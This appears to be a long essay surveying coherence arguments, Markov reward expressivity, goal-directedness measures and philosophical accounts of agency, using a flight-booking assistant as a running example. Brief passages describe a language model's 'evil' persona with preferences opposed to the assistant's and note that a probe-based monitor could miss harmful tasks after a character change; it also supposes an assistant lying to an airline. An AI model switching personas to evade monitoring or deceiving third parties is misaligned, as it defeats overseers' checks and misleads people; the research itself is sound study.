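In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024), an agent acts in a deterministic environment, where the current state and the agent's action determine the next state. A policy specifies the agent's action for each state and time, and utility depends only on the final state. If every final state has the same utility, all policies are optimal. The theorem identifies the policies that are optimal only in this trivial case.

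Suppose the assistant has one last chance to change a ticket, free of charge, before check-in closes. The table shows the ticket it ends up with under each of three policies.

| Ticket held | Upgrade | Keep | Rotate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | Direct | Overnight |
| One-stop | Direct | One-stop | Direct |
| Overnight | Direct | Overnight | One-stop |

The first policy is optimal if the direct flight is the best. The second is optimal only if all three flights are equally good. When the assistant holds the direct ticket, it could switch to either of the others but keeps it, so the direct flight must be at least as good as both. The same reasoning applies to the one-stop and overnight flights. Rotating, as the assistant with the £100 rule would, fails for the same reason.

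The assistant has three possible choices for each of three starting tickets, so there are 27 policies. The theorem excludes the six that lead to a different final ticket from each starting ticket. The other 21 fit some values that aren't all equal, though most of them require a tie for the best flight. If there are no ties, only three policies fit, and each ends with the same ticket whichever ticket it starts with.

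With more steps, the proof works backwards. The value of a state at an earlier time is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. If the agent can reach both A and B from two different states at the same time, and moves to A from one and to B from the other, then A and B must have equal value. The final states that the policy then reaches from them must also have equal value. If a chain of such equalities connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only if all final states have equal value. Otherwise, the agent's choices rank the groups of tied states without cycles, and numbering the groups in order gives values for which the policy is optimal.

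A choice can reveal something about an option that wasn't immediately available. Suppose an airline allows changes only between the overnight and one-stop flights and between the one-stop and direct flights, and there are two rounds of changes. An assistant that keeps its overnight ticket in both rounds could have switched to the one-stop and then to the direct flight. If its policy is optimal, the overnight flight must be at least as good as the direct one.

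The restriction still permits detours. If the assistant can switch to any ticket for free, it can keep rotating through the flights, provided it makes the right choice in the last round. If each change costs £1, we can include the traveller's bank balance in the final state, and rotating becomes a waste of money again.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that the result depends on giving no rewards before the end. If we can add rewards at earlier steps, we can make any policy optimal by giving large enough rewards for whatever it does. They compare this to electric fields. Charges can be arranged to produce any field, but in a region with no charges the possible fields are much more limited. Similarly, they think coherence constrains agents mainly when their choices serve distant goals. They think many people who raise the triviality objection have misunderstood this, though not Shah, who knew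 the objection was misleading on its own.

The theorem does not assume any trades or swindlers, and it extends to agents that are only nearly optimal. For example, if an assistant always keeps its ticket and never loses more than one unit of value by doing so, then no two flights differ in value by more than one unit.

But the proof doesn't work when the agent is uncertain about the current state, as an assistant usually is. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why we should expect a superintelligence to have a utility function of this restricted kind. Shah doubts that we should, and notes that utilities over momentary states can't capture everything people care about. For example, an assistant might get the traveller the same seat whether it lied to the airline or told the truth, and a utility function over the resulting state might not distinguish the two.

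### A reward for each step

In reinforcement learning, every step usually contributes to utility, but the reward for each action depends only on the current state and the action, and sometimes on the next state. Researchers call such a reward Markov. The utility of a history is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected value of such a sum.

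This restriction rules out very little when applied to a single policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a reward of 0 for the actions a policy allows in each state and −1 for all others. Any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal for the reward built from it, including a policy of constant twitching.

The limits appear when a goal connects one step with another. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who uses rewards to convey a task to a learning agent. The task might be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of histories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

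One of their examples has two states and two actions, and we can turn it into a return trip. The assistant books a flight out and a flight home, each by day or overnight. The traveller is equally happy with any combination except two overnight flights. Let the rewards for day and overnight flights be a and b on the way out, and c and d on the way home.

| Out | Home | Total reward | Acceptable? |
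|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Day | a + c | Yes |
| Day | Overnight | a + d | Yes |
| Overnight | Day | b + c | Yes |
| Overnight | Overnight | b + d | No |

The first two totals must be equal, so c = d. The first and third must be equal, so a = b. But then the fourth total equals the others, so the unacceptable trip is optimal too. Discounting the second flight doesn't change this.

Alice could instead require only that every acceptable trip gets more reward than the unacceptable one. A reward of 1 for each day flight and 0 for each overnight flight achieves this, with totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Bob will then always book two day flights, even though Alice didn't mind which of the acceptable trips he booked.

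Some goals fail even the weaker condition. Suppose the traveller wants the same airline in both directions and doesn't care whether it is X or Y. XX and YY together contain the same four rewards as XY and YX, so the two matching trips can't both beat the two mixed ones. Skalse and Abate give the example of the task "always go in the same direction". They prove that a set of policies can be exactly the optimal ones only if it consists of every policy that chooses from a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

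A programmer could fix the airline problem by including the outbound airline in the state and rewarding a return flight with the same airline. The programmer could keep adding to the state until it contained the entire history. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show that the reward hypothesis then holds trivially for any preferences that satisfy the four axioms. The reward for each step is the change in utility when that step is added to the history, so an agent would need to remember the entire history to calculate it.

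For rewards that depend only on the latest step, Bowling and colleagues find that the four axioms need one addition, which they call Temporal γ-Indifference. Let t·A be the history A with a step t added at the beginning. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires that for every step t there be a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B)).

Adding t to the start of two histories can shrink the difference in utility between them, but only by a factor, γ(t), that is the same for every pair. Bowling and colleagues state this without utilities, as indifference between lotteries. If γ(t) = 1 and t is an hour's wait, then an even chance of "wait, then the direct flight" or "the one-stop now" must be exactly as good as an even chance of "wait, then the one-stop" or "the direct flight now". The traveller has a one-half chance of waiting in both lotteries,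 and must not care which flight the wait delays.

Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards r(t) such that

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A).

To get this from the axiom, let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. The left side of the axiom becomes u(t·A) − u(t), and the utility of the single step t is its reward. (Most reinforcement learning uses the same discount at every step, which is stricter, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to that case.)

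The fifth axiom also rules out the goal of flying with one airline. Because γ(t) is never negative, an earlier step can weaken or remove a preference about what follows, but can't reverse it. A traveller with this goal, however, prefers X for the trip home after flying out with X, and Y after flying out with Y. This is not irrational, so I see little reason to expect a capable system to satisfy the axiom unless we chose the states with its goals in mind.

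If we know the states, the restriction is testable. Abel and colleagues provide efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a given task and environment, or establish that there is none. The restriction becomes useful for prediction when we keep the same rewards and change the environment. If we explain the twitching robot with a reward of 1 for each twitch, we should expect it to protect its power supply. With a reward of 0 for twitching and −1 for anything else, it has no reason to protect the supply, because its total reward is 0 whether it twitches three times or a thousand.

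### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Real systems make mistakes, so a useful test for goals has to allow for goals that fit a system's behaviour imperfectly. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's argument but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals: a system will seem goal-directed to us if it is useful to model it as a maximiser.

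Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned a similar idea into a measure in 2024, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. Arghal and colleagues trace it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we attribute beliefs and desires to a system because doing so lets us predict it. The measure works as follows:

1. The observer chooses the variables that the goal may concern, such as the fare.
2. Each utility function over those variables yields a prediction. Better actions are more likely, and the choices are otherwise as random as possible. In a single decision, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βU), where U is its expected utility and β measures how reliably the agent pursues the goal.
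3. The score is how much better the best of these predictions does than guessing uniformly at random, using the average logarithm of the probability given to what the agent actually did.

Suppose the assistant repeatedly chooses between two flights, and which one is cheaper varies at random. If it picks the cheaper flight 90 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that flight a probability of 0.9. The score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits.

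| Assistant's behaviour | Picks the cheaper flight | Score for fares |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheaper flight | 100% | 1 bit |
| Usually takes the cheaper flight | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Always takes the first flight listed | 50% | 0 bits |
| Always takes the dearer flight | 0% | 1 bit |

The last assistant gets the highest possible score because a preference for high fares predicts its choices perfectly. The one that takes the first flight listed scores 0 when the variable is the fare, but it would score 1 bit if the observer had chosen position in the list instead. The twitching robot scores 0 for any variable its twitches don't affect, and gets the highest possible score if the observer includes the twitches themselves. So the triviality objection returns if the observer can choose any variables.

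A low score can also reflect a lack of skill. An assistant that cares only about price but misreads the fares a quarter of the time scores 0.19 bits. Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) address this problem with a measure that accounts for what an agent's skills would allow it to achieve.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask instead how many reward functions a policy is good for. An environment with ten states and four actions has about a million policies that choose a fixed action in each state. Each is optimal for some reward function, but some are near-optimal for randomly drawn reward functions much more often than others. Xu and Rivera score a policy by dividing the probability of finding it this way by the probability of drawing it when policies are chosen at random. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero almost everywhere,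 so that an agent has to plan several steps ahead to collect them.

They trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of policy in 10,000 randomly generated environments of this size. The most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that the classifier rated as goal-directed did this less often and kept more states within reach. The theorem about final states also excluded the policy of staying put, although an agent that is already in the best state has good reason to stay there.

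### A language model in a grid

In a February 2026 study, Arghal and colleagues fixed the goal in advance as reaching a target square and compared the agent's moves with the shortest routes, instead of using maximum entropy goal-directedness. The agent was OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, which could see the whole grid. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open floors to mazes.

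The model made the optimal move every time on the open grids and 67 per cent of the time in the mazes. The share of optimal moves fell from 97 per cent on the smallest grids to 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the target, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than moving in a particular direction by default. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the target every time.

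The useless key that attracted the model in one version of the test also influenced its behaviour when there were two equally short routes. When the key was on one of them, the model picked it up in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the target in 71 per cent of runs with the key and 76 per cent without it. An observer who considered only the target square would miss the key's influence.

A wrong move might also be sensible for an agent with mistaken beliefs about the grid. We could always invent mistaken beliefs that fit the move, since beliefs are as unconstrained as utilities. Arghal and colleagues tried to measure the agent's beliefs instead. They trained a small neural network to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. It classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and on average placed the agent and the target less than two squares from their true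 positions. They then worked out the best moves on these decoded grids. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded grid.

Some of those matches must be luck, because a grid often offers two equally good moves out of four. Overall, the decoded maps predicted the model's moves slightly worse than the real grids did. About 83 per cent of moves were optimal on the decoded maps, compared with 87 per cent on the real ones. Allowing for several possible positions of the agent and the target improved the fit, but it also makes it easier for a move to count as right. It is also unclear whether the model used the decoded information, because altering its internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once.

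### What each restriction predicts

Suppose the assistant's login will expire before the last round of ticket changes unless the assistant spends a round renewing it. Whether we can predict that the assistant will renew the login depends on the restriction.

| Utility depends on | Will it renew the login? | What we have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| The whole history | No prediction | Nothing |
| The final ticket | Yes, if it needs the login to get a better ticket | It doesn't care how it gets the ticket, and knows what it can reach |
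| A reward for each state and action | Yes, if further bookings bring positive rewards; it has no reason to if the best it can get is 0 | We know the rewards and what counts as a state |
| The fare, chosen by an observer | Usually, if renewing saves money and it has reliably saved money before | Its past behaviour carries over to a new situation |

The restriction to final states is a strong assumption, but it gives the most general prediction. We don't need to know which flight the assistant prefers, only that it prefers another flight to the one it has booked and can't change the booking without the login. The observer's measure assumes less about the system, but it describes behaviour already observed. A system that saved money on ordinary bookings might never have had to renew a login, so its past behaviour may not show whether it would.

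Bales concludes that expected utility is informative only if we add constraints that are true of the systems in question. Adding constraints removes much of the argument's appeal, which was that it seemed to make predictions from minimal assumptions. The constraints might come from studying how developers train current systems, or from an argument that capable systems will have relatively simple utility functions. Shah expects that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function would have to be fairly simple. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that coherence arguments create pressure towards having goals, even if they don't guarantee them.

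Some constraints would matter more than others. Bales suggests that the predictions would be important if AI systems had goals with no limit on where or when they apply, like that of Omohundro's chess-playing robot. But Bales also wonders whether the mathematics of expected utility adds much once we know this about a system's goals. If we know that the assistant wants the cheapest ticket and needs its login to get it, we can predict, without calculating any utilities, that it will renew the login.

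## Whether having goals at all presupposes coherence

The constraints that Bales asks for might come from the idea of a goal itself. Any behaviour fits countless combinations of beliefs and desires, but we never seriously consider most of them. Several philosophers have argued that we have no choice about this. In their view, we can ascribe beliefs and desires to a system only if these make reasonable sense together:

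1. To have a goal is to be a system whose behaviour we can best explain by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.
2. Such explanations work only if the beliefs and desires mostly fit together.
3. Therefore a thoroughly incoherent system has no goals to speak of.

If this is right, any system with goals has some coherence, whether or not incoherence would put it at a disadvantage. "Coherence" here is looser than preference coherence and means that a system's beliefs and desires mostly fit with each other, with the information it has and with what it does.

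Philosophers call the first premise interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* also considers the main rival, representationalism, which requires internal states that play the roles of beliefs and desires. On that view, an assistant that only looks up its bookings in a table would have no goals. But representationalists may need coherence too. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists conditions for an internal representation to count as a belief, including that it be more or less logically consistent with the system's other beliefs.

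### Charity and prediction

Donald Davidson defended the second premise with a thought experiment in *Radical Interpretation* (1973). An interpreter meets a speaker of an unknown language and can observe only which sentences the speaker accepts, and when. Suppose the speaker accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains. The sentence could mean that it is raining or, if the speaker is always wrong about the weather, that the sun is shining. The interpreter can't work out what the words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, and vice versa. The only way to start is to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about obvious things. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Davidson thought an interpreter had to assume it, because otherwise no observation would favour one reading over another, and there would be no reason to think that the speaker believed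 anything.

Davidson applied similar reasoning to desires. In *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974), he doubted that anything could clearly convince us that someone preferred A to B, B to C and C to A without having changed their mind. The assistant that ignores price differences below £100 seems to be a counterexample, since its preferences form this circle and we can still understand them. We can do so because almost everything else about the assistant is coherent. It has the correct fares and applies the same rule to every pair of flights. If it also chose erratically between the two flights in each pair, we would have no reason to call the circle a set of preferences.

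Daniel Dennett's version starts from prediction instead of translation. We could predict a chess computer's moves from its circuits or its program, but it is usually easier to ask what a good player would do. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. We work out what a system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will act sensibly on both. Dennett's definition, quoted in List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) gives the example of software agents that planned a Valentine's Day party in a simulated world. It would be very hard to explain what they did without mentioning the party as a goal.

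On Dennett's account, coherence matters because it allows short descriptions. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, explain that a pattern is real, in Dennett's sense, if using it to describe a system is more efficient than recording every physical detail. When a system's beliefs and desires fit together, a few of them predict many actions. Otherwise, we need a new belief or desire for each action, and the description is no shorter than a list of the actions. The utility function built from the twitching robot's own movements fails for this reason.

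List's objection is that this can make agency seem to depend on the observer. Keeling and Street draw a contrast that suggests a reply. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man treats a volleyball as his friend. If two castaways each guessed what the ball was thinking, they would have no reason to agree, because nothing the ball does could correct either of them. But two people who guess whether a chatbot will refuse a request can check, and they will revise their guesses in the same direction.

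Wilder describes a more exact test in *do llms have beliefs*. An agent's belief about anything uncertain should summarise all the information it has about it. Once we know how likely the assistant thinks a delay is, learning whether the flight is delayed shouldn't help us predict what it will book. Strong language models come close to meeting this condition on simple decision problems.

### Acting as a whole

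Christine Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) starts from the agent's point of view, whereas Davidson and Dennett start from an observer's. She argues that an action, unlike a twitch, is something the whole agent does. If the strongest impulse simply determines what happens, the movement belongs to that impulse rather than to the agent. So when impulses conflict, the agent needs a way of deciding between them that counts as its own. Following Plato, Korsgaard compares this to a city with a constitution. The citizens disagree, a procedure settles the matter, and the result is the city's decision even for those who opposed it.

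For a person, the procedure is acting on a principle, and Korsgaard argues that the principle has to be general. Someone who decided only for the present occasion, accepting no implications for similar ones, would be indistinguishable from whichever impulse was moving them at the time. There would be a series of impulses but no one making the choices. An agent therefore unifies itself by acting on principles that it is prepared to apply again. An agent that does this poorly still acts, though defectively, just as a house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a bad one.

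Korsgaard's unity is closest to integration of parts, though her demand for general principles adds some behavioural consistency. It doesn't guarantee preference coherence. The assistant whose three components vote on each pair of flights always follows its constitution, but its preferences are still circular.

David Enoch asked in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) why anybody should care about meeting such standards. Somebody who learns that they don't qualify as an agent could be content to be a "shmagent", which is like an agent but without the unity. A developer could take the same attitude to software. If a booking system finds good flights, it hardly matters to the developer whether the bookings count as the system's actions. We may be able to use the constitutive argument to identify which systems are agents, but we need a separate argument to show that capable systems will be agents.

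### A smoker, an assistant and two characters

A smoker who wants to quit has conflicting desires, but nobody concludes that the smoker has no desires. The smoker buys single packets instead of cartons, pays for nicotine patches and gets annoyed when a friend offers a cigarette. The wish to smoke and the wish to quit together explain this behavior well, given the smoker's ordinary beliefs about cigarettes and patches, though neither wish explains all of it alone. In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), Davidson suggested thinking of an irrational mind as divided into overlapping parts, each fairly consistent, where something in one part can cause an effect in another without being a reason for it. For Korsgaard, smoking in these circumstances is a defective action. On any of these accounts the smoker has goals, so the second premise is plausible only because it includes the word "mostly".

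The travel assistant that values an hour at £50 under one phrasing and £5 under another is also easy to interpret, once we know which phrasing has which effect. If every rewording instead produced a different price, with no pattern, no estimate of what an hour is worth to the assistant would help us predict its next booking. But it might still book flights to the right city and take the cheaper of two otherwise identical tickets. We could say that it wanted to get the traveller there, and to save money when nothing else was at stake, but had no goal about how to trade money against time. Incoherence can remove one goal and leave others in place. It would remove all of them only in what Wilder describes as a completely disordered agent, whose response to one situation doesn't help us predict its response to another.

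Some rewordings should change what a system wants because they contain instructions, and a system that responds to them is no more incoherent than an employee who follows new instructions. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to estimate a utility for each task. They then trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to predict these utilities. When they added a sentence such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed closely in line with the model's choices (the correlation was about 0.95).

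Gilg and colleagues also used prompts to give a model different personas. The utilities of its ordinary assistant persona and an "evil" one had a slightly negative correlation, at −0.15. This is close to a case in which each persona has orderly preferences but the personas disagree. Such a system looks badly incoherent if we treat it as one agent, but if we treat it as two, we can state each agent's goals and use them for prediction. The first premise doesn't specify what counts as "a system", so the argument alone doesn't settle which description is right.

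### How much coherence interpretation needs

An agent can violate the axioms of expected utility theory and still have goals we can recognise. Someone with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album violates completeness, and someone with the Allais preferences violates independence. The assistant with the £100 rule violates transitivity, and the one that will accept no risk at all of ignoring a shutdown request violates continuity. The constitutive argument therefore supports only a minimum of coherence, much less than a utility function requires. It also gives us no reason to expect a system that barely meets this minimum to become more coherent later.

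Davidson sometimes set a stricter requirement. In later work, he proposed starting with a speaker's preferences about which sentences are true, and using Jeffrey's decision theory to work out the speaker's beliefs, desires and meanings together. This method treats these preferences as if they satisfied Jeffrey's axioms. Wilder similarly sees no way to answer the triviality objection without some standard of rationality, but adds that people never fully meet such standards. Just as we can predict a chess player by looking for good moves while allowing for some bad ones, we can use expected utility theory to interpret a system whose preferences only roughly fit it.

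The coherence can also be local. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis recalled believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. The three beliefs can't all be true. Lewis described his beliefs as broken into fragments, none of which contained all three, with different fragments guiding him in different situations. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly from north-east to south-west. Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) similarly explains what a person does in one kind of context by one consistent set of beliefs, and what they do in other contexts by another.

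Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo built a decision theory on this idea. In one of their examples, somebody can't think of an English word that ends in "mt", but answers immediately when asked whether "dreamt" does. A single set of beliefs would have to either include this fact or leave it out, so Elga and Rayo instead use a family of probability functions, one for each condition under which the person might have to choose. The person maximises expected utility at each step, using whatever information is available then.

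If fragmented minds have goals, a system can be inconsistent as a whole without counting as thoroughly incoherent. But the triviality objection returns unless we limit the number of fragments. Suppose we attributed a separate fragment to the assistant with erratic prices for every request. It would be coherent within each fragment, but we still couldn't predict how it would handle the next request. Fragments are useful only when there are far fewer of them than choices to explain.

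### Whether there is any reason to be coherent

Even if agents must be somewhat coherent, they may have no reason to care about coherence, as Niko Kolodny argues in *Why Be Rational?* (2005) and later papers. Suppose an assistant has recorded both Gatwick and Heathrow as a flight's departure airport, and the ticket shows Gatwick. The ticket is a reason to delete the Heathrow entry, and an assistant that follows its evidence will end up consistent. Deleting the Gatwick entry would make it just as consistent, but would send the traveller to the wrong airport. According to Kolodny, what matters is believing what the evidence supports and intending what there is reason to do. People who do this will usually be coherent, but they have no further reason to aim at coherence.

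Alex Worsnip defends coherence as a separate part of rationality in *Fitting Things Together* (2021). One difficulty for Kolodny is that reasons sometimes permit more than one choice. If a direct flight and a one-stop are equally good for a traveller, it is reasonable to intend to take either one but irrational to intend to take both. Kolodny can reply that the traveller has an ordinary reason not to have both intentions, since she will waste one of the tickets. On Worsnip's view, the incoherence itself gives her a reason to rule out the combination from the start and deliberate only about which flight to take.

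Worsnip's definition of incoherence also suggests a better version of the second premise. Roughly, attitudes are incoherent if part of what it is to hold them all is being disposed to give one up when fully aware of them. Suppose the smoker intends to quit today, knows that quitting means not buying a packet, and intends to buy one. Many people hold such attitudes by not thinking about them together. But if the smoker thought about all three at once and felt no pressure to change any of them, we would doubt that the smoker really intended to quit. On this version, an agent can have goals despite a great deal of conflict, provided it tends to resolve the conflicts it notices.

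We could try this on the travel assistant by pointing out that it valued an hour of the same traveller's time at both £50 and £5 on the same day. If it then used one price consistently, this would be some evidence that it had a goal but had applied it badly. If it agreed that the prices conflicted but kept using both, we would have less reason to think that it had any goal about the traveller's time.

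If Kolodny is right, an AI system that gets better at responding to evidence and reasons will lose the inconsistencies that come from mistakes, but it may keep others, such as choosing differently each day between two flights that suit the traveller equally well.

### What a chatbot wants

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Lederman look for something whose behaviour we can predict with a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires, without dividing the system too finely. They conclude that the model as a whole, meaning the trained network behind all of a chatbot's conversations, doesn't qualify. They ascribe beliefs and desires to instances of it, such as the model running in a single conversation.

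Goldstein and Lederman describe the desires of an instance as "HHH+0". Instances tend to be helpful, honest and harmless, as their developers train them to be, and they also pursue goals given in the prompt. If a traveller asks for the lowest fare, we can predict that the assistant will look for a cheap ticket but won't lie to the airline to get it. Such predictions sometimes fail, but they are easy to make and often right.

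Beckmann and Butlin object that a chatbot can change character during a conversation without anybody telling it to. If a user keeps asking a model to focus on its own experience, it may gradually begin to describe itself as conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this character Aura. HHH+0 doesn't predict Aura's behaviour, because Aura's goals come neither from the assistant's training nor from an instruction.

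Beckmann and Butlin also tested how such a character persists. A language model stores intermediate results for the earlier parts of a conversation and uses them to produce the next word. They took a conversation in which Aura had appeared and, without changing the text, moved the stored results for the model's own replies towards the ordinary assistant. When asked "who are you?", the model called itself a ghost in the machine in all ten attempts before the change and a language model in all ten afterwards. The character therefore depends partly on a stored internal state, so representationalists as well as interpretationists have some reason to take it seriously.

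We could still suppose that one agent plays all the characters. Keeling and Street compare this with two people playing Dungeons & Dragons, one as a ruthless queen and the other as a bard. We could attribute minds to both the players and their characters, but the players' minds are enough to explain the game. The players' wish to keep the game going and their ideas about the characters explain everything the queen and the bard do, as well as what happens when a player steps out of character to complain about the rules. Keeling and Street think this kind of explanation fails for a chatbot, because nothing behind the characters has a coherent psychology of its own. They conclude that the characters themselves have the beliefs and desires.

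The experiments with personas give this conclusion some support. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe trained only on the assistant also partly predicted the evil character's preferences (correlation 0.24), even though the two characters' preferences were slightly opposed. When the researchers added the probe's direction to the model's activity on one task and subtracted it on the other, the model chose the first task about 95 per cent of the time, averaged across six characters. When they swapped the two, that fell to about 5 per cent. The characters therefore share some of the processes that evaluate tasks. But the researchers found no clear sign of preferences that stayed the same whichever character was active, which we might expect if a single agent were playing them all. They tested only seven characters, so such preferences might still appear elsewhere.

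Whether a chatbot is incoherent depends on which of these things we count as the agent. The table shows what each choice implies if the assistant character values an hour at £50 in one conversation and £5 in another, or if a conversation begins with the assistant character and ends with Aura.

| What has the goals | Different prices in two conversations | A change of character in one conversation |
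|---|---|---|
| The model | One agent with conflicting goals | One agent with conflicting goals |
| The conversation | Two agents that disagree | One agent whose goals change |
| A character within one conversation | Two agents that disagree | Two agents, one after the other |
| A character wherever it appears | One agent with conflicting goals | Two agents, one after the other |

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers defends a version of the second row that ties the agent to the thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin think the last three rows are all serious candidates. An argument for the second row is that Aura has access to everything the assistant worked out earlier in the conversation, much as a person whose personality changes after a brain injury may keep their memories. An argument for the last two is that the goals we would use to predict the assistant's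 behavior help little in predicting Aura's.

The argument from exploitation applies differently in each row. If two conversations are two agents, they can value time differently and neither has to accept a loss by its own standards. But the traveller who reopens the booking still pays the change fees, so the developer has a reason to make the conversations agree even if no agent in the system has one.

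Treating the characters as separate agents also limits what we can learn from studying one of them. The probe scored benign tasks higher than harmful ones when the assistant character was active, but lower when the evil character was active. A monitor that used the probe to detect tasks the assistant dislikes could therefore miss harmful tasks after the character changed.

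## Systems made of parts with different goals

Even if we count each character or conversation as a separate agent, the system that contains them still has to make a single choice, such as which flight to book. If the parts each satisfy all four axioms but disagree with one another, whether the whole system satisfies the axioms depends on how it combines the parts' preferences.

The idea that a mind has parts is at least as old as Plato's *Republic*, in which Leontius wants to look at some corpses and is disgusted with himself for wanting to. Plato takes such conflicts as evidence that reason, spirit and appetite are separate parts of the soul. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, explained intelligence in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as the work of many small processes that are not intelligent on their own. The psychiatrist George Ainslie described a person as a population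 of competing interests, in which the wish for a drink can override the wish to stay sober once the bar is close enough. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, applies the idea to language models. Training may give a model one part that tracks helpfulness and another that tracks harmlessness, and Kulveit thinks we lack a good mathematical theory of how such parts make up a larger agent.

### Majority vote

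The assistant whose three components voted on flights had circular preferences. From best to worst, the first component ranked the flights overnight, direct, one-stop; the second ranked them direct, one-stop, overnight; and the third ranked them one-stop, overnight, direct. By majority vote, the direct flight beat the one-stop, the one-stop beat the overnight flight, and the overnight flight beat the direct one.

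The assistant could stop after two votes and book the winner, but whoever coded the order of the votes would then in effect choose the flight. If the assistant votes on X against Y and then puts the winner against Z, it books Z. Starting with Y against Z leads to X, and starting with X against Z leads to Y.

Voting can even lead to a result that every component ranks below the starting point. Suppose all three components rank a delayed direct flight, X−, just below X. Starting from X, the components vote to switch to Z, then to Y, and then to X−, which beats Y by two votes to one.

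These rankings are not rare. McKelvey proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) that when options vary along several dimensions, such as price, duration and comfort, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other.

Some patterns of disagreement never produce a majority cycle. Feld and Grofman note in *Partial single peakedness* that a cycle always involves three voters whose rankings rotate as these do. No cycle can arise if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks last, one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks in the middle. If every component had an ideal price and liked flights less the further their prices were from it, none would rank the one-stop flight last, because its price lies between the other two. But the component with the ranking Z-X-Y does rank it last.

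Foresight also stops the cycling, but it leaves the assistant with whichever ticket it started with, much as vetoes did for the committee. In *Stability of Decision Systems* (1980), the economist Ariel Rubinstein considers voters who refuse a change they like if it could lead to something they like less than the present state. Suppose the assistant holds X. The component with the ranking Z-X-Y prefers Z, but it can foresee that the other two would then vote for Y, which it ranks last, so it votes to keep X. For the same reason, the assistant would keep Y or Z if it started with either.

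A single person who compares options on three criteria, and picks whichever wins on two of them, can also end up with circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued, partly from experiments, that utility theory can't describe many people's economic preferences even approximately, because it requires preferences to be transitive.

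### Adding up the utilities

The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 what a whole must look like if it is to satisfy the axioms and also respect its parts. His theorem has four assumptions:

1. Each part's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. So do the preferences of the whole.
3. If every part regards two lotteries as equally good, so does the whole.
4. The parts and the whole all use the same probabilities.

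It follows that the utility function of the whole is a weighted sum of the parts' utility functions, plus a constant:

U(whole) = c + w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

Assumption 3 allows negative weights, so the whole could systematically oppose one of its parts. We can rule this out by requiring the whole to prefer any lottery that is better for some part and worse for none.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof about dividing fruit between two people that works equally well for an assistant that books a flight and a hotel. Suppose the utility of one component depends only on the flight, and is 1 for a direct flight, 0.8 for a one-stop flight and 0 for an overnight flight. The utility of a second component depends only on the hotel, and is 1 for a good hotel, 0.5 for a plain one and 0 for a bad one. Suppose also that the assistant as a whole has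 a utility of 1 for the direct flight with the good hotel and 0 for the overnight flight with the bad hotel. We want to find its utility for the one-stop flight with the plain hotel.

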